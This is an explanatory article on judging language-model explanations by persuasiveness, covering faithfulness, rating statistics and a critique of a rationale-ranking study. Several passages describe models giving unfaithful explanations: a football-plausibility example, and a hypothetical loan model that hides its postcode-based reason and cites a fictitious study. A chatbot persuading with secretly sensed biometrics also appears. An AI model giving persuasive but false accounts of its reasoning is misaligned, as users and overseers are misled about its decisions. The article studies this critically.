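# Persuasiveness as a measure of explanation quality in language models

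## What persuasive, plausible, faithful and valid mean for an explanation

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. When someone asks it to choose between options, it can give a few sentences of reasons along with its choice. Researchers call these sentences a free-text explanation, a rationale or a justification. One way to grade an explanation is by its persuasiveness, which is how much it moves readers towards accepting the choice, or how much readers think it would.

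*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses free-text explanations alongside highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most, and chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Free text can include material that isn't in the input, which makes it pleasant to read but harder to check.

In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) ranked such rationales by persuasiveness. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend one of two arguments for the position "Flu vaccination should not be mandatory". The first is that people have a right over their own bodies. The second is that forcing people into a system they distrust may turn them against conventional medicine altogether. The model recommends the first. Its stated reason is that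 this argument rests on a clear ethical principle that applies across situations, while the second, though valid, may persuade less. Readers can judge that reasoning good or bad, but there is no correct answer to check it against.

### The four properties

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation sounds to a reader, regardless of what produced the answer. The literature does not clearly separate it from persuasiveness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and note that other writers call this "persuasiveness". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the two words as synonyms. The distinction is useful because a reader can find an explanation reasonable without changing their mind.

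Both properties depend on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor sees flawed reasoning or invented content in the same text.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what actually led the model to its answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example of unfaithful explanations. A model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the two labels swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but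 together they suggest that the model chose B because of its position, which neither explanation mentions.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process behind it and so loses information. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) contrasts "descriptive" strategies, which are as faithful to the model as the format allows, with "persuasive" ones, which deliberately give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences and habits of thought.

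Validity of evidence concerns the facts and sources in an explanation: whether they are real, whether the explanation describes them correctly, and whether they support the conclusion. It is separate from faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing an accurate description of a model's decision process with correct argumentation for the task. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, illustrate the gap with a person who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 without knowing that multiplication comes before addition. The person's account of the steps is honest, and it may convince anyone who shares the mistake. The answer is wrong all the same. (Elaraby and colleagues use "validity" more narrowly, for a rationale that is grammatical and coherent.)

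### One loan decision, four explanations

An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. An applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,650 of it towards existing debts, and asks to borrow a further 15,000. The model declines. When the bank's engineers rerun the application without the debts, the model still declines, but when they change the postcode, it approves. So the postcode produced the decision, and the debts played no part in it, though they would have been a reasonable ground for declining.

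| Explanation | Persuasive | Plausible | Faithful | Valid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More than half of the applicant's income already goes on debt, which leaves little room to repay another 15,000." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The applicant lives in postcode 4417." | No | No | Yes | No: true, but no reason to decline |
| "A 2024 central bank study found that seven in ten borrowers with debts this large default within a year." | Yes | Yes | No | No: there is no such study |
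| "The applicant has other debts." | No | Yes | No | Yes, though weak |

The entries for persuasiveness and plausibility are guesses about how an ordinary loan officer would respond, and only a test on readers could confirm them. The entries for faithfulness follow from the engineers' reruns. If the debts had driven the decision, the same sentence about income and debt would have been faithful. Faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model, so nobody can judge it from the text alone. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human ratings cannot establish it.

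A persuasiveness ranking would put the sound point about debt and the fictitious study near the top and the postcode at or near the bottom, even though only the postcode would give the applicant grounds for a complaint. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the opposite but less dramatic failure, in which rationales are true to the model but "no one can use" them.

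### Two senses of persuasiveness

Studies use "persuasive" for two different measurements. One is a reader's opinion of how convincing a text is, or of which of two texts is more convincing. The other is a change in what the reader believes or does.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) contains a simple recipe for measuring change. A person reports agreement with a proposition on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The persuader supports the proposition if the person starts at 50 or below (s = 1) and opposes it otherwise (s = −1). The score is

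$$(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$$

so that a positive number always means movement the persuader's way. Someone who goes from 30 to 45 scores 15. Someone who starts at 80, hears the case against and ends at 70 scores 10.

Automated tests differ in the same way. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, compared nine of them. In one, a language model judges which of two rationales is better. Another records a simulated listener's stance before and after an exchange, and a third counts the dollars a simulated victim gives a con artist. The researchers observe that persuasiveness has no gold standard, so they examine whether the tests agree rather than which one is right.

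Researchers who study health and political messages have argued for years over how well people's ratings of a message's effectiveness predict its actual effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between rated effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, after correcting for measurement error. Critics reply that a correlation across people need not hold across messages, as Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) recount in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

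A made-up example shows how that can happen. Three people read explanation A, rate it 9, 7 and 5, and shift their beliefs by 8, 6 and 4 points. Three others read explanation B, rate it 8, 6 and 4, and shift by 9, 7 and 5. Across all six people, higher ratings go with larger shifts (correlation 0.83). But A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and B has the larger average shift (7 against 6), so choosing the better-rated explanation would mean choosing the one that shifted beliefs less.

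That is possible, but whether it happens often is an empirical question. Carrella and colleagues defend the ratings, citing a longitudinal experiment in which anti-vaping advertisements that viewers had rated more persuasive were followed by lower susceptibility to vaping much later. But advertisements are very different from a model's rationale for choosing an argument, so the link would need to be tested separately for such rationales.

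Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured both rated persuasiveness and attitude change in the same conversations. Twenty-four people each talked four times with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, secretly at first and then openly after the experimenters disclosed the sensing halfway through. While the sensing was secret, it raised rated persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, sensing was also associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position, so ratings and attitudes moved together in this comparison. After the disclosure, ratings were lower, but there was no detectable drop in attitude change. The study is small, and disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could explain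 the lower ratings.

A rater who picks the more persuasive of two rationales is giving an opinion about the texts, which doesn't show whether either one changed anyone's mind.

### What "well-justified" adds

An explanation is persuasive, in either sense, if it convinces readers or if someone expects it to. It is well-justified if its reasons are true, relevant to the conclusion, and strong enough to support it. A well-justified explanation could still convince no one. In the loan case, the fictitious study persuades readers but doesn't justify the conclusion.

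The usual definition of persuasion does not include such a standard. Dementaviciute and colleagues define persuasion as any intentional effort to influence opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to how people make decisions. This includes both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which covertly exploits the other person's reasoning.

Good arguments can still be effective ones. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) reviews evidence on speakers who avoid stating their conclusion openly, a tactic that argumentation theorists regard as questionable. These speakers persuaded both well-educated and less-educated audiences less than speakers who stated their conclusion. These results give some hope that persuasiveness can stand in for quality, but they concern particular tactics and do not follow from what "persuasive" and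 "good" mean.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded of it, even when it is correct. A system built to persuade would therefore be doing something its user did not ask for.

### Why researchers turned to persuasiveness

Most earlier work on free-text rationales used tasks with a known answer, so researchers could check whether a rationale helped a model or a person reach it. This check is not possible for many practical questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction within law. On easy legal questions, one can test whether persuasion leads decision-makers to the right answer more often, but on hard ones "there is no ground truth". Comparing a rationale with a human-written reference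 answer does not help much either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people who label hate speech read the same post differently and give different, equally defensible reasons.

Elaraby and colleagues faced this problem with arguments on controversial topics. They borrowed an idea from recommender systems, where a persuasive explanation helps a user understand why the system suggests an item and accept the suggestion. They defined persuasiveness as how convincingly a rationale justifies recommending one argument over another. Because the task is subjective, they had raters compare rationales in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

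*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) found human annotation a workable test of "persuasibility" mainly for uncontroversial tasks, such as spotting objects in pictures. In complicated tasks, different groups of users may annotate differently. Persuasiveness is most attractive as a measure for these complicated tasks, where readers are least likely to agree on it, so studies have to report how much their raters agreed.

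### Measuring agreement and comparing rankings

Simple percentages flatter raters, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs of rationales. If each picks the left-hand rationale half the time, chance gives 50 per cent agreement and kappa is 0.6. If each picks the left-hand one 90 per cent of the time, chance gives 82 per cent agreement and kappa is about −0.11, which means the raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

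Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters. It copes with missing ratings and with ordered or numerical scales. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Elaraby and colleagues' raters reached 0.56 on which of two rationales was more persuasive, well above chance and well short of consensus.

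Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), compares two orderings of the same items. With no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. If two judges rank five models alike except that they swap the top two, ρ is 0.9. The statistic uses only the order, so a hair's breadth between two models counts as much as a wide gap.

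Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on the same fifteen models and found a mean correlation (ρ) of only 0.25 among the eight tests that gave reliable scores. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on a third. With fifteen models, a single correlation is imprecise (its standard error is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero), but the researchers judged that sampling noise was unlikely to explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them, which lowered their persuasiveness rank regardless of their skill.

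## How people came to rank arguments in pairs

Well before language models wrote rationales, researchers were asking people which of two texts was more convincing. The method comes from computational argumentation, a field that uses computers to find, analyse and grade arguments. Its early data came from ordinary people arguing online.

### Arguments from debate websites

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected arguments from two debate websites. They chose 16 debates, such as whether schools should make physical education mandatory, and took 25 to 35 short arguments from each side. They paired every argument with every other argument on the same side, which gave 16,927 pairs. Because both arguments in a pair took the same side, a rater's own opinion on the question would not favour either one.

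Five paid online workers judged whether the first argument in each pair was more convincing than the second, less convincing, or equally convincing. The researchers told them to be objective, to set aside their own position, and not to judge whether the proposition was true. The workers also had to write a reason of 30 to 140 characters. After checking the work, the researchers had about 56,000 reasons that matched the accepted verdict on a pair.

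One pair on physical education shows what the workers responded to. In the first argument, the writer claims that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from a lack of physical activity. In the second, the writer claims that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers preferred the first, one of them because it "uses statistics". The fifth called it a tie because neither argument cited evidence. In giving their reasons, none of the five mentioned whether the number was right, and they were not asked to check.

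Habernal and Gurevych also wanted to know whether such preferences can form a ranking. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A, the three arguments form a cycle and none can come first. To test this, the researchers built a network for each topic, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. They added one pair at a time and left out any pair that completed a cycle.

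Each topic had 529 pairs of arguments on average. The researchers set aside 26 with unreliable verdicts and 103 ties. Of the roughly 400 that remained, they had to leave out 35 when they added the most reliable verdicts first, and 60 when they added the least reliable first. When they included ties, they had to leave out 132 pairs even with the better ordering, which suggests that people recognise a winner more consistently than a tie.

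The final set of 11,650 pairs contains no cycles because the researchers removed every pair that made one. They removed few pairs, which is better evidence that the preferences were orderly than the lack of cycles in the final set.

### Pairs or scores

Ranking arguments in pairs helps because people have no common scale for convincingness. One rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, but raters who see two arguments side by side can judge each against the other. Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) make the same case in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, noting that pairwise labels are often more consistent than numerical ones.

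In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) at IBM tried both methods on the same arguments. They collected 6,257 arguments, each 8 to 36 words long, from debate-club members and the general public. The arguments addressed 22 motions, including the one on flu vaccination that Elaraby and colleagues later used to elicit rationales.

Raters judged single arguments by saying whether they would recommend the argument, as it stood, to a friend preparing a speech. The question began "Disregarding your own opinion on the topic", and an argument's score was the share of raters who answered yes. For pairs, raters were asked "Which of the two arguments would have been preferred by most people", which required them to predict other people's preferences. Neither question measured whether an argument changed the rater's own mind.

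Between 15 and 17 people rated each item, and at least a fifth of each person's answers were to hidden test questions with known answers. The team discarded the work of people who failed too many test questions, agreed too little with other raters, or said yes to at least 80 per cent of the single arguments. In each of the 14,000 pairs, the two arguments differed in length by no more than 20 per cent, so that raters would have to judge them on something other than length. Their individual scores differed by at least 0.2, so that there was likely to be a winner.

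Raters agreed much more when they judged arguments in pairs than when they judged them singly, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.10. Part of that advantage arose because the team had left out the most evenly matched pairs. This selection also raised the result of the consistency check, which looked for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Among 892 sets of three arguments in which raters had judged all three pairs, 96.2 per cent had no cycle. Random choices would give 75 per cent, because only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle.

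The two methods gave the same winner in 75 per cent of pairs, and in 84.3 per cent of pairs whose single scores differed by more than 0.5. So the yes-or-no scores were informative despite the low kappa, because averaging many noisy answers cancels some of the noise.

Comparing every pair takes many judgments, because n arguments make n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. That is 528 pairs for 33 arguments and 499,500 for 1,000. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) went back to rating arguments singly for its much larger collection of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. Ten people answered the yes-or-no question about each argument, again regardless of their own opinion. The team limited arguments to between 35 and 210 characters, used hidden test questions, and recruited 600 raters who had been reliable in earlier tasks. One of their two scoring methods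 gave more weight to raters who usually agreed with others. If two raters with reliability 0.2 say yes and two with reliability 0.1 say no, the score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, while a simple average would give 0.5.

Gretz and colleagues then had people compare some of the arguments in pairs, and dropped pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent of raters agreed. The higher-scored argument won 66 per cent of the time when the two weighted scores were within 0.25 of each other, and 90 per cent of the time when they were between 0.5 and 0.75 apart. Single scores can therefore separate strong arguments from weak ones, but they do not reliably rank arguments with similar scores.

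### Turning wins into a ranking

A pile of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking, especially when some arguments have faced tougher rivals than others. The usual solution is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive number, its strength, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Suppose arguments A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1.

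| Pair | Probability that the first wins | Expected result in 30 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67 | 20–10 |
| B against C | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 | 24–6 |

Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same probabilities. The odds also multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1. The model therefore rules out cycles, and it also implies that the first two contests determine the odds of the third.

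In practice, researchers know the results and estimate the strengths by finding the values that make those results most probable. With these values, each argument's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the table, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16, and strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 reproduce those totals exactly. An argument that wins half its contests against strong rivals gets a higher strength than one that wins half against weak rivals, a difference that a simple count of wins would not show.

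The model produces a ranking even when the preferences don't support one. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 to 10, all three get the same strength and the model predicts an even contest for every pair. Someone who saw only the strengths would conclude that raters had no preferences, when they had clear ones that no ranking can express. The strengths are also relative to the pool, so an argument can come first because it is good or because the others are bad.

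### The longer argument usually wins

In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) tested the rule of picking the longer argument on Habernal and Gurevych's pairs. It matched the workers' choice 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for Habernal and Gurevych's best system, which used about 64,000 features of the text. The two methods' accuracy was also strongly correlated across topics (0.96), so most of what the system had learned may have been length.

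When the workers explained their choices, they mostly said that the winner had more facts, more reasons or more detail, and an argument with more of these tends to be longer. Their choices therefore do not prove that they were lazy or easily impressed. But padding also makes an argument longer, so the verdicts alone don't show whether a worker rewarded content or length.

IBM paired arguments of similar length, and the longer one won only 55 per cent of the time. When Toledo and colleagues tested their version of the longer-argument-wins rule on the 2016 data, it was right 76 per cent of the time. A language model that they trained on the matched pairs picked the winner 80 per cent of the time, so the raters were responding to something besides length. The more polished argument didn't always win either. In one pair about fossil fuels, raters preferred an argument about acid rain that was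 full of typing errors to a cleanly written one about making room in the market for other kinds of energy.

To look more directly at what raters valued, Gretz and colleagues had three experts grade each of 100 arguments from 1 to 3 on ten more specific qualities. The top and bottom fifths differed most on whether the argument helped to settle the issue (by 0.72 points) and whether it helped to persuade (by 0.64). This is some evidence that the scores reflect substance, though the experts, too, judged from the text alone.

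### Students who vote for explanations

The texts so far were arguments for a position. In *Modelling Argument Quality in Technology-Mediated Peer Instruction*, Bhatnagar, Desmarais and Zouaq (2023) ranked explanations, an early use of convincingness for texts that justify an answer. Their data came from an online teaching tool in which a student answers a multiple-choice question and writes a short explanation. The tool then shows earlier students' explanations, some for the same answer and some for a different one. The student can switch answers, keep the answer but choose someone else's explanation as more convincing, or keep their own explanation.

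When a student chooses another student's explanation, the choice counts as a vote for that explanation over their own. The researchers turned these votes into scores using three methods, including the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained several kinds of language software to predict the scores from the text. The questions ranged from ethics to science and mathematics, and the success of the predictions was "highly dependent on the domain and the type of question". The features that make an explanation convincing may therefore differ between subjects, so a ranking from a single subject should not be applied to explanations in general.

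Students who switch answers have changed their minds, so their votes measure persuasion more closely than a rater's opinion does. However, the score also counts votes from students who kept their answer but liked another explanation better. It also depends on which explanations the tool shows. Those that win votes early appear more often and so collect more votes, while later ones may rarely be shown.

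Unlike most of the debate arguments, many of these explanations support an answer that is either right or wrong. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that an explanation can be convincing and well structured yet incorrect. They settled for measuring convincingness because they found it too difficult to measure how much each explanation helped students learn. For example, questions often involve several skills at once, and each student sees an explanation only once.

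### Language models take over the comparing

Because the number of pairs grows so quickly, researchers have tried handing the comparisons to language models. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 13,952 pairs to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The pairs came from 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Each model judged every pair three times over on each of three qualities:

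- logical quality, or whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion;
- rhetorical quality, or whether the argument would persuade its audience;
- dialectical quality, or whether it helps to resolve the disagreement.

The models answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The researchers took the majority answer from the three runs, counted a tie as one win for each side, and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. They compared the results with judgments by crowdworkers, not experts.

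The best model, Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its instructions, agreed with the crowdworkers on 52.9 per cent of pairs. Always answering "A" would have scored 46.9 per cent, and random answers scored 35.8 per cent. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate. But their calculation gives always answering "A" an average kappa of 0.427, when it should score zero under the usual formula. If the model used the three answers about as often as the workers did, its kappa under the usual formula would be roughly 0.2.

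The ranking of arguments is a better measure of what the model added. Llama-70B's ranking had a correlation (ρ) of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.12 for the rule of always choosing "A". Two other models tended to choose "B" whichever arguments they saw, and this order effect left their rankings almost unrelated to the human one. None of the 12 models is more recent than early 2025, so current ones may do better.

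Llama-70B did about equally well on all three qualities, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.49, but this doesn't show that it could distinguish them. The models weren't told to ignore the other two qualities when judging one, and the researchers warn that a model might rate a flawed argument's logic too highly because the argument sounds confident.

The large models' rankings matched one another far more closely than they matched people's. The ranking from Qwen2.5-72B, without worked examples, had a correlation of 0.82 with Llama-70B's but only 0.47 with the crowdworkers'. The two models may share preferences that people don't have. Noise in the human data could also explain some of the difference. Only one worker judged each pair on each quality, so there is no way to know how often two workers would have agreed.

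## Ranking model-written rationales by persuasiveness

Elaraby and colleagues had raters compare the reasons that language models gave for preferring one argument to another. Raters in the earlier studies had compared arguments. The models tested date from 2023 and are now obsolete, so the ranking of them is mainly of historical interest. The method is still in use, and Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted it for one of the nine tests they ran in 2026.

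In one of the study's examples, the topic is "Gambling should be banned" and both arguments oppose a ban. The first is that young people should be taught about the harms of gambling, and the second is that people don't really get addicted. The models all chose the first but justified it differently. The least persuasive of the three printed rationales, from Llama2-13B-chat, is that the first argument offers a more practical solution. GPT-4's rationale adds that education and prevention are a proactive approach. The most persuasive, from Llama2-70B-chat, also criticises the second argument for playing down addiction, which might alienate an informed audience. The raters did not have to judge whether this guess about the audience was right.

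### From nine models to 204 comparisons

Five of the nine models were from Meta's Llama 2 family. Two were base models, trained only to continue text, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three were chat models, also trained to follow instructions, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Two more were Vicuna models, which other researchers made by further training Llama models on text from a stronger model. The last two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

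Each model received a topic and two arguments for the same side, and had to recommend one and explain why. Its instructions were to provide "a convincing reasoning why you choose this argument over the other one". So the ranking compares how well models argue for a choice when asked to be convincing, and their ordinary explanations might rank differently. The words "over the other one" also invite criticism of the rejected argument, and such criticism was the feature most closely linked to persuasiveness.

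The printed prompt also refers to a "human decision" and "human reasoning", which the rest of the paper does not explain. The researchers probably didn't give the models the right answer, since the three strongest models all picked the winner on only 207 of 400 argument pairs.

A fair comparison required all the models to defend the same choice. Elaraby and colleagues started with 400 argument pairs from Toledo and colleagues' collection, spread evenly over 20 topics. They kept a pair only if all nine models had picked the argument that human annotators preferred, which left 30 pairs. They did the same with 1,534 pairs made from Gretz and colleagues' larger collection, which left 144.

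This filter removed every rationale for a choice that the annotators had rejected, so the study can't show whether a model's reasons become less persuasive when its recommendation is worse. Someone who reads the reasons to catch bad recommendations would want to know this. The comparison could still have been fair if the researchers had only required the models to agree with one another, which would also have let them keep any pairs on which all nine models chose the loser. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoided the filter by telling every model which argument to defend.

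The filter kept 30 of the 400 pairs. It would have kept 98 if only the seven instruction-tuned models, and not the two base models, had needed to pick the winner. The base models did not end up in the ranking, because their rationales kept failing the next check.

In that check, three crowdworkers looked at each of the 270 rationales (nine for each of the 30 argument pairs). They rejected any that were ungrammatical or incoherent, and any that only repeated the chosen argument. One rejected rationale only stated that argument 1 was more convincing than argument 2, and another copied the chosen argument's sentence about a "crude invasion" of the body. The researchers counted rejected rationales as unpersuasive without asking anyone to compare them, and they concede that the filtering may have removed some rationales that readers would have found persuasive.

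Nine rationales make 36 possible pairs, so 30 argument pairs give 1,080 comparisons. The researchers randomly selected a third of these (360) and discarded those with a rejected rationale, leaving 204. The base models probably account for nearly all of that loss, since 15 of every 36 comparisons involve at least one of them. Three workers judged each remaining comparison. They chose the more persuasive rationale or called the two equal, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

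### From wins to an average rank

A rationale gets one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. For rationale $r_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( 1 \cdot [r_i \succ r_j] + 0.5 \cdot [r_i = r_j] \right)$$

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol $\succ$ means "is more persuasive than".

Suppose there are seven rationales for the same choice, one from each model. Raters prefer rationale A to four of the other six, rate it equal to the fifth, and prefer the sixth to A. A's score is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 out of 6. If the other six rationales score 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, A comes second. Higher ranks are better, so the top rationale gets rank 7 and A gets rank 6. If the same model's rationales get ranks 7 and 5 on two other argument pairs, its average persuasiveness rank is (6 + 7 + 5)/3 = 6.

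Converting scores to ranks discards the margins between rationales. Rationale A would have rank 6 whether it nearly matched the winner or barely beat the third-placed rationale. Like Bradley–Terry strengths, ranks also depend on which other rationales are in the pool.

The formula comes from *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, in which Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used it to rank passages in search results. They had a language model compare each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and gave each passage half a point if the two answers conflicted. They broke ties in the final scores by using the order in which search software had originally listed the passages. Rationales have no original order, and Elaraby and colleagues do not explain how they ranked tied scores.

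Counting wins is also less reliable when some comparisons are missing. A rationale that is compared with only two others can score at most 2, however good it is. The Bradley–Terry model handles incomplete results better.

### How far the raters agreed

In a first trial of the form check, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.53 on whether a rationale passed and 0.27 on the reason it failed. After the researchers rewrote the guidelines and disqualified workers who missed hidden test questions, agreement rose to 0.76 and 0.71.

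Other workers judged each rationale that passed for contrast and novelty. A rationale has contrast if it gives a reason the other argument lost, and novelty if it adds information or a point of view found in neither argument. To qualify, workers had to get at least eight of ten practice questions right. Agreement (alpha) among qualified workers was 0.82 for contrast and 0.31 for novelty. Among workers who had not taken this test, it was 0.17 and 0.18 on the same rationales.

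Trained raters can recognise contrast reliably, but not novelty, at least with these instructions. Any finding about the effect of novelty is therefore weak.

As mentioned above, alpha for persuasiveness was 0.56. Social scientists often want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Those thresholds suit tasks in which raters are supposed to find the same thing in a text, but judging persuasiveness is not such a task. A majority vote reduces the noise from careless answers, but it also hides the readers who were persuaded by something else.

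A practice round with ten pairs of rationales suggests that differences in length and detail may have influenced how much the raters agreed. In five pairs, the two rationales differed greatly in length and detail, and the raters agreed perfectly on which was more persuasive. In the other five, the lengths were similar, and agreement was lower (alpha = 0.55).

### The ranking

In the table, a higher average rank means a model's rationales were more persuasive. The spread is the standard deviation of the ranks. The last two columns come from GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge to cover all the comparisons.

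| Model | Human raters (spread) | GPT-4 as judge, 30 argument pairs | GPT-4 as judge, 144 argument pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-chat | 7.00 (1.09) | 6.57 | 6.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 (1.55) | 5.92 | 5.82 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.18 (1.16) | 6.14 | 5.08 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.36 (1.56) | 4.67 | 4.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.63 (0.80) | 4.39 | 3.75 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 3.14 (1.46) | 3.85 | 4.15 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 2.28 (0.48) | 3.42 | 3.75 |

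Llama2-70B-chat came first with both kinds of judge, which was notable at the time because anyone could download it, whereas GPT-4 was the leading commercial model. When the researchers split the 144 argument pairs by the difference in quality between the two arguments, Llama2-70B-chat came first for both close and clear choices. This eases the worry that the filter may have kept mostly easy choices, though the result covers only the pairs that passed the filter.

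However, the top figure, an average of 7.00 with a spread of 1.09, is puzzling. Elaraby and colleagues compared seven models on a scale they describe as running from 1 to the number of models compared. A model can average 7.00 only if it comes first every time, and then its spread would be zero. The figures are the same in the preprint and the published version.

The most likely explanation is that the two rejected base models still occupied the bottom place, rank 1. Ranks from 1 to 7 average 4, but the seven figures in the table's third column average 4.99, almost exactly one place higher. Llama2-13B-chat, the lowest-ranked model in the table, has an average of 2.28 and a spread of 0.48, which is what five ranks of 2 and two ranks of 3 would give, so it never came last. If the base models shared rank 1, the other models would have ranks from 2 to 8, and an average of 7.00 would be high but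 not perfect. The order of the models would stay the same.

The decimals in the human ranking also suggest that it covers only 11 of the 30 argument pairs, or 7 for the two smaller Llama chat models. All seven averages and spreads fit whole-number ranks over those counts. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average of 5.18 is 57/11, and Vicuna-13B's 4.36 is 48/11. The paper does not report these counts, but 360 comparisons are enough to cover ten argument pairs completely, so the researchers may have sampled whole pairs instead of spreading their comparisons over all 30.

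With 11 argument pairs, GPT-4's average rank has a standard error of about 0.47 (1.55 divided by the square root of 11), and GPT-3.5-Turbo's has one of about 0.35. The gap of 0.54 between them could easily be due to chance. Llama2-70B-chat's lead of 1.28 over GPT-4 is a little more than twice its standard error, if the two models' ranks vary independently. The human data therefore give fair support for placing Llama2-70B-chat first, but little for the order of models with similar average ranks. When GPT-4 judged the 30 argument pairs, it ranked GPT-3.5-Turbo above itself.

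Missing data may also have improved the standing of the two smaller Llama models. If they have only seven ranks each, their rationales probably failed the form check on the other four argument pairs. Their averages would then leave out their worst attempts.

The study also concludes that larger models and instruction-tuned models write more persuasive rationales "for all datasets". Size may well matter, but persuasiveness did not rise steadily with it in these results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model far outranked the smaller ones, but the 13-billion one ranked below the 7-billion one with human raters and in every ranking that GPT-4 produced. Vicuna-13B usually, but not always, beat Vicuna-7B. GPT-4's own results can't be used as evidence about size because OpenAI had not disclosed how large the model was.

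In the 2026 adaptation, Dementaviciute and colleagues compared persuasiveness with general ability instead of size. Across fifteen models, they found a correlation (ρ) of 0.65 between persuasiveness ranks and scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

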